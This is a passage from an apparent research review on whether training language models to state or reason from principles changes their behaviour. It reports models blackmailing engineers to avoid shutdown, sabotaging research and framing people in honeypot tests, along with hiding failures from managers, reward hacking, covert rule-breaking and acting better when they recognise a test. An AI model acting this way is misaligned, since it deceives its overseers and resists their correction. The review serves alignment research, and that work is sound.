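| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities, 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one slightly less, two unaffected |
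| Longer tasks with tools, for an entity's benefit | No detectable effect |

The table suggests that the link between stated preferences and behaviour weakens as the behaviour becomes less like answering a question about preferences. It disappears in the longer tasks. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are almost the same question, so it isn't surprising that the answers agree. Every row uses the same models and preferences, so differences between models or in the quality of the preference measure can't explain this pattern. The correlations with refusals are stronger evidence of a link than those with advice, because the models treated users differently without announcing a preference. Slama and colleagues also point out that their prompt for donation advice described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

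*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to some of the choices made by seven models, and the ranking correctly predicted 94 per cent of their other choices of the same kind. But the preferred outcomes didn't reliably work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict how they would play economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would make for themselves.

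The studies also differ in whether they check if preferences shared across models could explain their results. Slama and colleagues showed that each model's preferences predict its own advice, but not that they predict it better than another model's preferences would. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on similar experiments, reports that different models have much the same preferences. So some of the correlation between a model's preferences and its advice may reflect preferences that most assistants share. This hardly matters to a user who wants to know what advice to expect, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether one model differs from the rest.

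A model's past choices can predict new ones without any statement of its values. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, ranked models' values from their replies to chat questions. The rankings predicted which of two values a model would favour in new questions between 62 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They also partly carried over to longer conversations. But when the researchers rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, it generally refused them as often as before. A firm rule about what to refuse seems to override the other values, so predictions based on those values can fail.

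The models in the donation study had no reason to advise against their preferences, but an assistant that has to choose between an honest report and a finished task has a reason to act dishonestly despite saying it values honesty. That statement is also very general. Writing a report after hours of testing is more like the long tasks in which Slama and colleagues found no effect than like giving advice.

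The assistant's past behaviour in similar cases would be a better guide for the manager. If it has no record yet, the behaviour of similar assistants is the next best guide for some kinds of conduct. Other models' measured behaviour correlated at 0.73 with how a given model's lying varied across situations, compared with 0.08 for the model's own account of itself. But other assistants' behaviour is a poor guide where assistants differ from one another. In one of the two evaluations of whether models follow company policy, the correlation was −0.09, so the manager would have to test her own assistant.

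## Training models to know, state and reason from principles

The manager can only test the assistant she has, but its developer can change it. Researchers have run many experiments close to the ideal one, in which only one of two copies of a model learns to endorse a principle. These experiments are easiest to interpret when no later training rewards the model for breaking the principle.

### Four things a developer can train

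Teaching a model to endorse honesty could mean any of the first three things in the table. The fourth is training the model to act honestly. The last column gives the least that a model might learn in each case.

| What the developer trains | Example of training data | What the model might learn and no more |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the principle | An article about an assistant that never misleads its users | What its developer wants |
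| Statements of the principle | A questionnaire on which the model rates honesty 6 out of 6 | The approved answer |
| Reasons for the principle | Advice to a user on why her manager needs to know about two failed tests | How to argue for honesty |
| The conduct itself | A test report that includes both failures | To be honest in reports of that kind |

Real training data rarely fit one row. An example response that reports the two failures and explains why the manager needs to know about them trains both conduct and reasons, and it may also state the principle.

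### From demonstrations to advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train its own models not to do this. The researchers used three honeypot evaluations, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the chance in 22 per cent of runs on average.

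They think the cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The researchers first trained the model on examples of the right conduct. They generated dilemmas much like those in the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts only reduced the rate of misconduct in the tests from 22 to 15 per cent.

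Next they changed how the model wrote its example responses by giving it an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. In the most successful version, the instruction told the model to think carefully, act openly within the rules and oppose deception. The assistant still refused the bait in every transcript they kept, but it now reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1 per cent.

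The third kind of data contained no honeypots. A user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around a safety rule for a good purpose, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. To produce it, Claude wrote and improved the users' questions, drafted answers, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. The table compares the results. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

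| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypot-like dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without improving the questions | Not stated | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | Not stated | 19% |

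The success of the advice data is the strongest evidence from these experiments that teaching a model to reason about a principle can change what it does. In training, the assistant only advises someone else who has a dilemma, while in the tests it has tools and something to gain. Similarly, Ruth might spend a few weeks advising colleagues about their awkward reports and then stop leaving failures out of her own. Professors of ethics also discuss other people's dilemmas, yet they behave only about as well as their colleagues. The comparison is a little misleading, because fine-tuning directly alters the machinery that produces a model's actions, and a seminar only gives people ideas to consider.

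The model trained on advice data also did best overall in a broader automated assessment that Kutasov and colleagues ran outside the honeypots, while training on honeypot-like dilemmas brought little improvement. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. In situations far from its training, that model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, but a developer that looked only at the honeypots would have thought the problem solved, because the model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests.

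### Did the reasons do the work?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in training data matter more than the actions. They show that two sets of responses can contain the same refusals but have very different effects. However, the instruction that produced the better set probably changed more than the reasons. In one transcript they quote, written without the instruction, the assistant already gives an ethical reason for refusing to sabotage a competing system, which is that doing so "would compromise my integrity". In another, written with the instruction, the assistant also plans to document the problem openly, argue that the humans are using a bad performance measure, and go through the proper channels. Responses like this may teach a model better options as well as better reasons.

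The rewriting step raises the same difficulty. Claude had drafted its advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, and advice about a dilemma normally includes reasons. But training on the unrewritten drafts left the rate at 19 per cent, hardly better than no extra training. So including some reasons in the data isn't enough, and we don't know whether the rewriting improved the reasons, the recommendations or both. To find out, someone would have to keep the recommendations fixed and replace the reasons with equally careful text about something else.

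A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), comes close to this. They trained a model on maths questions with boxed final answers, then tested whether it would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

| Training examples | Answers boxed outside maths |
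|---|---|
| Boxed maths answers only | 10.3% |
| With a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, but without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| With "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The added sentence, which the researchers call a reason, states the model's policy without explaining why it boxes answers. The experiment therefore tests whether training a model to say it follows a rule makes it follow the rule. It did, even when the model got no direct training on the box, seemingly because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers tends to act consistently with that statement. An assistant that starts every report with "I always include failures" might include more of them for the same reason.

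The neutral sentence doesn't mention boxes, but it produced about three-fifths of the improvement, and de la Fuente and Conmy don't know why. Other neutral sentences gave rates as low as 21.5 per cent. The content of the policy statement may account for as few as 32 of the 84 percentage points between the first two rows, so comparing only those rows could overstate its effect. Some of the improvement in Anthropic's experiments could likewise come from features of the text unrelated to ethics.

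De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models to show concern for animals and to argue against being shut down. For comparison, they made versions of the training data that kept the practical recommendations but replaced the characteristic reasons with ordinary ones. Models trained on the characteristic reasons scored higher on both traits. For animals, though, a judging model gave marks for expressing concern, which the researchers had removed from the comparison data. The result shows that a model trained to give a reason will give it again in new conversations, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model acts on that reason.

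### Reciting the constitution and following it

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training. They trained a base model on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, then gave it some ordinary training in conversation. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures come from a different starting model and a single honeypot, so we can't compare them directly with the 22 per cent above.

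The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model can't simply have copied the right response to the test. But many of them described good conduct and the character's reasons for it, so the model learned more from the documents than the wording of some principles. In a separate experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories reduced misalignment without any documents about the constitution.

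A model might learn to recite the constitution and still not follow it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. Those that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less often. The researchers infer that the models had to some extent internalised what they read.

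The fall in blackmail shows that the documents taught more than recitation, but it doesn't show that knowing the constitution improved the models' conduct. A model trained on more of these documents learns more about the constitution and also sees more descriptions of AIs behaving well. Either could reduce blackmail, and in both cases better recall would go with better behaviour. A more informative test would be to train several models on the same documents and see whether those that happen to remember the constitution better also behave better. Another would be to teach the text of the constitution without describing anyone who follows it.

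The models also answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think". Adding high-quality example conversations to the training didn't close this gap, and the researchers found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model may have learned that Claude doesn't deceive people without fully treating this as a fact about itself, which would be a partial failure of possession. But both questions only elicit statements, and models' statements about themselves are a poor guide to their conduct.

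The effects of the documents survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but this was a mild test because that training rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. In another of their experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy used a model that had learned to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to do harm for its own sake in test scenarios. Later fine-tuning on harmless examples that had nothing to do with the philosophy could erase this improvement while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The improvement lasted better if the model had also had midtraining.

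### OpenAI's less encouraging result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much weaker effect. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing fictional AIs that have a chance to misbehave and choose not to. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents describing AIs that choose to misbehave, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, but no safety training.

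On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the one that had read about bad AIs did worst. The gap was smaller than in an earlier study by Tice and colleagues, who created the documents and found about 75 per cent aligned answers against 60. It was smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the documents.

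Documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs had similar effects on five of the seven chat-based tests. The copy trained on documents about good AIs did better on a test of blackmail, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on all seven tests as the copy trained on neither.

The last tests were agentic, meaning the model had to carry out a task and not just reply. They measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on coding problems that have no honest solution. The three copies' average results on these tests didn't differ significantly.

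OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model. If so, they may mainly help the model recognize temptations. A model trained on thousands of stories about AIs facing temptation may notice a temptation sooner, whether or not the AIs in the stories resisted. It could do so without sharing the values of the AIs that behaved well.

The studies differ in so many ways that they may not conflict.

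| | Anthropic's document training | OpenAI's midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly in tempting situations |
| Amount | Up to about 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Ordinary conversations and, in some runs, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training |
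| Compared with | No documents | No documents, and documents about bad AIs |
| Main tests | Blackmail and other honeypots | Multiple-choice questions, chat, and agentic tasks |

The amount of text was about the same, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Whether the documents were about the model itself can't fully explain it either, since Anthropic got an improvement from fiction. The later training may matter more. Anthropic trained its models to be well-behaved assistants, while OpenAI trained its models to get right answers to hard problems.

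On the blackmail test, the only one the two studies nearly share, both found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs helped. But OpenAI also tested documents about badly behaved AIs, and a model trained on these was no more likely to blackmail than a copy trained on neither kind. Anthropic ran no such comparison, so some of the fall from 65 to 19 per cent in its study might have come from training on so much text about AI ethics, rather than from the specific values in the constitution.

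One of the dataset's creators has replied that the team made it in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might have more effect on agentic tasks. The creator also points to some scheming tests on which the good documents helped. OpenAI's results include two, one on collusion between AI agents and one on falsified logs. But the model trained on them did worst of the three on a test that involved checking a long document. With three models and several tests, we should expect each model to do best on some tests by chance.

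### Training ratings, reactions and self-descriptions

A developer would need very little data to make a model honest if training it to say that honesty matters were enough. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Survey-to-Behavior*, training three small open models to answer a questionnaire about values. Each item described a value, and the model rated from 1 to 6 how far that value motivated its actions. In most runs, they trained the model to give one value a low rating and keep its usual ratings for the rest.

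They then tested the models on items the models hadn't seen, on moral disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in text-based adventure games. For the games, they trained several ratings at once. The last column of the table shows how much the models sought power before and after training meant to reduce power-seeking, on a scale where a player that chooses at random scores 100.

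| Model | Average fall in the target rating | Average shift in moral verdicts | Power-seeking in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 points | 2.9% | 94 to 97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2 points | 11.4% | 128 to 102 |
| Falcon3 7B | 1.9 points | 0.9% | 94 to 94 |

All three models learned to rate the target values lower by about the same amount, but only Qwen3 8B changed its conduct much. Even its shift in verdicts is smaller than it looks, because the measure adds the drop in one verdict's probability to the rise in the opposite verdict's. A shift of five percentage points therefore counts as ten. When Nie and colleagues trained Llama on ratings meant to reduce immoral acts in the games, it committed slightly more of them. So we can't tell from a model's new answers whether its conduct has changed too.

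Training a model on how it reacts to events may generalise further. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a few hundred brief replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who believes they are incapable would. Other sets of replies expressed different beliefs about the self, such as being capable, lovable or worthless. After training, all ten models more often chose replies that fitted the trained belief on parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered. The share of such choices started at about 17 per cent and rose by 14 to 24 percentage points.

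The training also changed some behaviour. The researchers gave factual questions to models that had learned to sound either incapable or capable. Both groups knew the answers equally well, but on questions that both could answer, the "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know". The training data did not mention factual questions. However, models that had learned to sound unlovable showed no clear change in behaviour.

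The effect was stronger when the model learned the reactions as its own. When the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of a person named Sam, the shift on the questionnaire fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points in one model, and it was smaller still when they appeared as examples on a worksheet. This may help explain the gap between what Claude thinks and what "you" think, because documents about Claude also describe someone in the third person. But Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations. A developer might need documents to teach the model what the principle is, and examples in the model's own voice to get the model to adopt it.

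The wording of a principle can also matter. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short constitutions for an agent that dislikes gambling with resources. They had a precise target, which was to value an amount of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

An agent with these preferences values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should take a sure $39 over the coin flip but prefer the coin flip to a sure $37. Some constitutions were declarative and described the agent, with lines such as "I am risk-averse". Others were procedural and contained instructions for a certain kind of decision.

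In training, the model answered open-ended questions about risky decisions. A copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions acted as a teacher, and the model learned to answer as the copy would without seeing the constitution. On all four models, declarative constitutions produced the intended choices more often than procedural ones. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the results worse. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than the type of constitution or the examples, and two models from one family learned the character much better than two from another.

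"I am risk-averse" describes the agent but gives it no reason to avoid risk, so this result doesn't support teaching reasons. It fits better with the boxing experiment, in which a general statement about the self carried over to new situations. For our principle, it suggests that "I don't mislead the people I work for" may be better training material than "when writing a test report, list the failures". The result may not carry over to honesty, though, because risk aversion is a preference between gambles and honesty is a constraint on what one says to people.

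Training one value can also alter others. All four risk-averse models came to favour short-term rewards more, which nobody had intended. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models to prefer responses that expressed one of 15 values. Training on any of these values, including honesty, made the models sound more human and more validating towards users. This side effect is unhelpful in an assistant that has to tell an impatient manager about failed tests.

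### Rewarding the conduct instead

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding good conduct directly produced broad improvements, which suggests that teaching principles is not the only method that generalises. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, often under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for showing the traits. They used no synthetic documents beforehand to teach it the behaviour.

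The new model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning without this material. It also improved on subjects it hadn't practised. Training only on conversations about health made the model less deceptive on tests unrelated to health, and training that left out health and science still improved its answers about health. The count of 44 doesn't measure the size of the improvements, and some of the benchmarks probably overlap.

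This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that demonstrations of good conduct had little effect. One possible reason is that Anthropic's demonstrations were all variations on one kind of trap, whereas the OpenAI conversations covered many subjects and traits. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety helps. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools. They also say that training on their honeypot-like dilemmas had similar effects with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning, so the choice of method may not matter much.

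Rewarding conduct also partly overlaps with teaching reasons. One of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's thinking. In a conversation, being honest about uncertainty is largely a matter of saying the right things, and a model rewarded for this may learn to reason from the principle without reading it. The OpenAI result does show that a developer needn't teach the principle first. Finding out which approach is better would require trying both on the same model with the same tests, which neither company reports doing.

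### When a model knows it is being tested

All these results depend on tests, and a model can pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. For example, OpenAI used a set of agentic tests from a 2025 study of scheming by Schoen and colleagues. These tests measure covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. If a model takes fewer covert actions after training, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at noticing when it is being tested.

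A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose an assistant never hides failed tests when it thinks it is being evaluated, and hides them 25 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises a fifth of the evaluation scenarios, the measured rate of deception is 0.8 × 25, or 20 per cent. If training then teaches it to recognise nine-tenths of them and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 per cent. At work, where it doesn't suspect an evaluation, the assistant still hides failures 25 per cent of the time.

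The assistant's behaviour in the test conforms to the principle, but for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. This failure of persistence is especially hard to detect because the evidence that would reveal it comes from outside the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways behaviour can come to depend on signs of a test. A model may just have picked up habits that fit the test material, or it may have different aims in different settings and act on them. The two look the same within the test. New kinds of test can expose habits tied to the old ones, as Anthropic's broader assessment did, but they are less useful against a model that recognises tests in general.

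Endorsement training could easily have this side effect. A model trained on thousands of stories about AIs facing temptation also learns what a scenario written to tempt an AI looks like. OpenAI acknowledges that its documents might make a model more aware of being tested without making it better aligned, and says it didn't control for this. The same concern applies to Anthropic's honeypot-like training data, but less to its advice data, in which the assistant faces no temptation. Anthropic used models whose pretraining ended before it published its work on blackmail, so their pretraining data couldn't have included that scenario, but they could still have recognized it as a likely test.

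A model may notice that it is being tested without writing this down, so reading its reasoning for such remarks can miss it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for traces of this awareness in six open models, using each model's internal activity to score how test-like a prompt was. At each model's best layer, a random test prompt scored higher than a random message from a real user more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet when the models answered questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal score was almost no help in predicting which responses would contain such a sign.

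Given these results, a model's silence about testing is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested. The researchers measured what the models wrote about testing, not whether they were more honest, so the results don't show that the models behaved better because they had noticed a test. The score may also partly reflect other differences between the prompts, because benchmark questions don't read like messages from ordinary users.

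More realistic scenarios would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test.

Everyday deception is easier to test realistically. For one chat test, OpenAI took real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which models tend to deceive the user and had each model write the next reply. In such a conversation, a model has little reason to think it is being tested. On this test, the model that had read about good AIs was about as honest as the one that had read about bad ones.

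## What happens when later training rewards breaking the principle

Whether an assistant stays honest through further training depends partly on what that training rewards. More honesty training should help, and training on chess problems may make no difference. But suppose the developer scores the assistant's practice reports by how much managers like them. Managers like to hear that every test passed, so the developer would unintentionally reward the assistant for leaving out failures.

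We can call later training "opposing" if it rewards breaking a principle the model has already learned, "supportive" if it rewards following the principle, and "neutral" if it does neither. Developers can create opposing training unintentionally. For example, they often train models on programming problems and reward any program that passes a set of automatic checks. If a program can pass the checks without solving the problem, the training rewards a kind of cheating that researchers call reward hacking.

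### Dispatching ships by a Charter

Baines and colleagues studied opposing training in an invented world, so that models couldn't already have learned its rules from ordinary text. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading voyages. A written Charter determines which crew gets each voyage and doesn't mention money. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage needs. Among the crews that qualify, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties. A dispatcher who cared only about profit would pick the crew with the lowest quote.

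The researchers made three copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one copy on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. After training in ordinary conversation, each copy learned the dispatching task from 8,192 examples, in which the answer was a single line naming the crew. In every example the Charter and profit favoured the same crew, so the examples taught the copies how to do the task without showing which motive to act on.

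The researchers then tested the copies on voyages where the Charter and profit favoured different crews. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones in which the two motives conflict and the dispatcher acts on one of them.

| Documents the model read | Task examples | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All neutral | 90% | 7% |
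| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Unrelated | All neutral | 37% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour the Charter | 77% | 9% |
| Profit | All neutral | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the Charter | 38% | 46% |

With neutral examples, the model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the control. But with 164 profitable examples, the rate fell to 13 per cent, only eight points above a control trained on the same examples. Increasing the documents from 190 million tokens to about a billion raised the rate only to 17 per cent.

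Only 2 per cent of the examples distinguished between the two motives, and all of those favoured profit. The other 98 per cent gave the model no information about which motive to act on, because either would produce the right answer. The model's odds of choosing the Charter's crew over the cheapest one fell from about 13 to 1 to about 1 to 6, a factor of roughly 80. If each of the 164 distinguishing examples had reduced the odds by 2.6 per cent, that would have been enough.

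The control copy had read nothing about the Charter, yet 164 examples of following it raised its rate from 37 to 77 per cent. That is most of the improvement that the other copy got from 190 million tokens of documents. In a further version, a tenth of the examples favoured the Charter and a tenth favoured profit. This mixture also removed most of the documents' effect. If the documents had given the model a firm motive, we might expect their effect to persist when the examples were evenly balanced.

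### The same answers in conversation

The Charter-trained copy that followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time was almost indistinguishable in conversation from the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues gave both a quiz on the seven rules that can decide between crews. They also asked each copy how it would pick a crew and counted the rules it mentioned. They checked whether the rules turned up in answers on other subjects, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. Finally, they asked general questions about whether to follow a rule or save money, such as whether to choose the supplier favoured by a fairness policy or a cheaper one. The two copies scored about the same on every measure, so an auditor who interviewed both would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

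The copies also responded differently to price. The Charter's crew cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. The copy trained on neutral examples chose the Charter's crew about as often however much extra it cost, while the other chose it less often as the price rose. The first copy behaved as if it had already decided to follow the Charter, which is part of having a settled commitment. The second seemed to weigh the Charter against the cost each time.

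The model seems to know the rules but rank profit above them, though a further test makes this less certain. The researchers gave some Charter-trained copies of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, reminders just before they assigned crews. Telling them to follow the Charter made no clear difference, but writing out all its rules did. If these copies simply preferred profit, it isn't obvious why seeing the rules again would change their choices. Perhaps they could recall the rules when asked about them but didn't use them when assigning crews. Or the full text may just have been a more forceful instruction.

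### Rules that nobody demonstrated

No developer can demonstrate honesty in every situation an assistant will meet, so documents about a principle would be most useful if they taught a model to follow it where it has seen no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with documents that covered all seven of the Charter's rules and task examples in which only five of them ever decided the answer. This time every example followed the Charter, so nothing in the training favoured profit.

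The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without training on documents about the Charter. For the other two rules, the documents raised the rate of compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. GLM-4.5-Air still failed to apply these two rules almost half the time, even though its training included extensive material about them and its examples showed only dispatchers who obey the Charter.

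Even this improvement came partly from examples, because about half the documents worked through particular assignments. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers replaced the worked cases with the same amount of general discussion of the rules. With the usual documents and neutral task examples, this model followed the Charter on 65 per cent of the voyages where the motives conflict, compared with 22 per cent for its control. With general discussion alone, it reached 37 per cent. General discussion therefore produced about a third of the improvement (15 of 43 points).

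### Quoting the Charter and choosing profit

In all these experiments the models learned the dispatching task by imitation. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, rewarding it for naming the right crew on voyages where the Charter and profit agree. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, reading about the Charter raised its rate of following the Charter by only eight percentage points over the control, and every copy came to favour profit slightly. With imitation, the same model had a larger advantage over the control, reported as 34 points in the paper's text but 20 in its full table of results.

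When the model could reason before answering, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank a little during the reinforcement learning. Its reasoning often used the Charter to rule out some crews, and sometimes quoted phrases that occurred only in the documents, but it then chose the cheapest crew anyway. An assistant that treated honesty the same way might remind itself in its reasoning that omissions can mislead the manager, list the two failed tests there, and then tell the manager only that testing is complete.

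The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the Charter's rules or was ignoring them. A model that remembered only some of the rules could narrow the choice to two crews and then have only price to decide between them, which would be a failure of knowledge rather than motive. To distinguish the two explanations, someone could look at voyages where the rules the model had already quoted were enough to determine the answer.

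### A case where the documents gave some protection

Baines and colleagues also report a less discouraging result. They repeated an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues, who had trained models on documents explaining a set of values and then on example responses that fit them. The test measured how often a model acting as an autonomous agent did something harmful. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 32B when the researchers reversed some of the example responses to go against the values.

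| Training | No reversed examples | 2% reversed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then examples | 6% harmful | 31% harmful |
| Examples only | 44% harmful | 65% harmful |

When 2 per cent of the examples were reversed to go against the values, the model that had read the documents did harm less than half as often as the one that hadn't. But the reversed examples raised its rate of harm by 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other model. The documents seem to have given the model a better starting point without making it less sensitive to bad examples. With 20 per cent of the examples reversed, it did harm 67 per cent of the time, which was no better than before any of this training. Another model, Qwen3 32B, was more robust and returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the examples were reversed.

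The difference from the Charter experiment may be due to what the model learned from the ordinary examples. In the dispatching task they were neutral, so only the opposing examples distinguished the two motives. Here, 98 per cent of the examples still showed the model acting on the values, but the other 2 per cent did considerable damage.

### Rewarding harmful answers

In the Charter experiments a model learned its principle mostly from documents, but a developer would normally do more than that. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a fuller method on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so if they appeared, they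 must have come from the training. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about the constitution, then on example answers that reasoned from it, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for following it.

This worked fairly well. The original model gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of dangerous requests that were disguised in a particular way. The models that had learned a constitution, which the researchers call character-trained, did so at most 1.4 per cent of the time. None of the models answered the same requests when they were not disguised.

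The researchers then rewarded both kinds of model for answering dangerous requests in the disguise, while still penalising them for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent. The character-trained models had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers also kept rewarding answers to some of the other requests for following the constitution, the rise was slower, but the rate still reached 65 per cent.

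Even the delay doesn't seem to have come from the rule against harm. The researchers trained another model on a constitution without this rule, and opposing training took about as long to corrupt it. A more general effect of the character training, perhaps greater caution with odd requests, may better explain the delay.

### Arguing the rule away

After the opposing training, the character-trained models still considered their rules. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request. After the same training, the original model argued this way before 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. One character-trained model reasoned that a request was about crime but not violence, although its constitution ruled out help with both violence and crimes that injure people, and stated that the wording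 of a request doesn't affect whether it is harmful.

This is motivated reasoning, because the model argues for a conclusion it is already inclined to reach, and it resembles moral disengagement in people. But the arguments probably don't explain why the models gave harmful answers, because the original model became just as harmful with far fewer such arguments. They are more likely to be left over from the character training, which taught the models to consult their constitution before answering. The researchers rewarded only the final answers, not the reasoning, so a model with this habit could earn the reward by still consulting its rules and deciding that they didn't apply.

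If so, the training preserved the habit of reasoning from the principle but reversed how that reasoning affects the answer. This should worry anyone who reads an assistant's reasoning to judge whether it takes honesty seriously. An assistant might write that it must never mislead the manager, note that she asked only for a short summary, and conclude that leaving out the failures doesn't count as misleading her.

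Khursheed and colleagues also tried reminding the models of their rules. In one test they put the constitution in the models' instructions, and in another they began the models' reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its level before the opposing training, so the problem wasn't that the models had lost track of the rule. They may have come to hold a narrower rule that forbade helping only when a request was plainly harmful, and their conduct fits that rule very well.

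Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll found similar reasoning in earlier experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train models to behave in a certain way, then gave them a constitution that forbade that behavior, and the models reasoned their way around it. The newer result shows that the same thing can happen when the constitution is part of the model's training, not just its context.

### Rules with and without reasons

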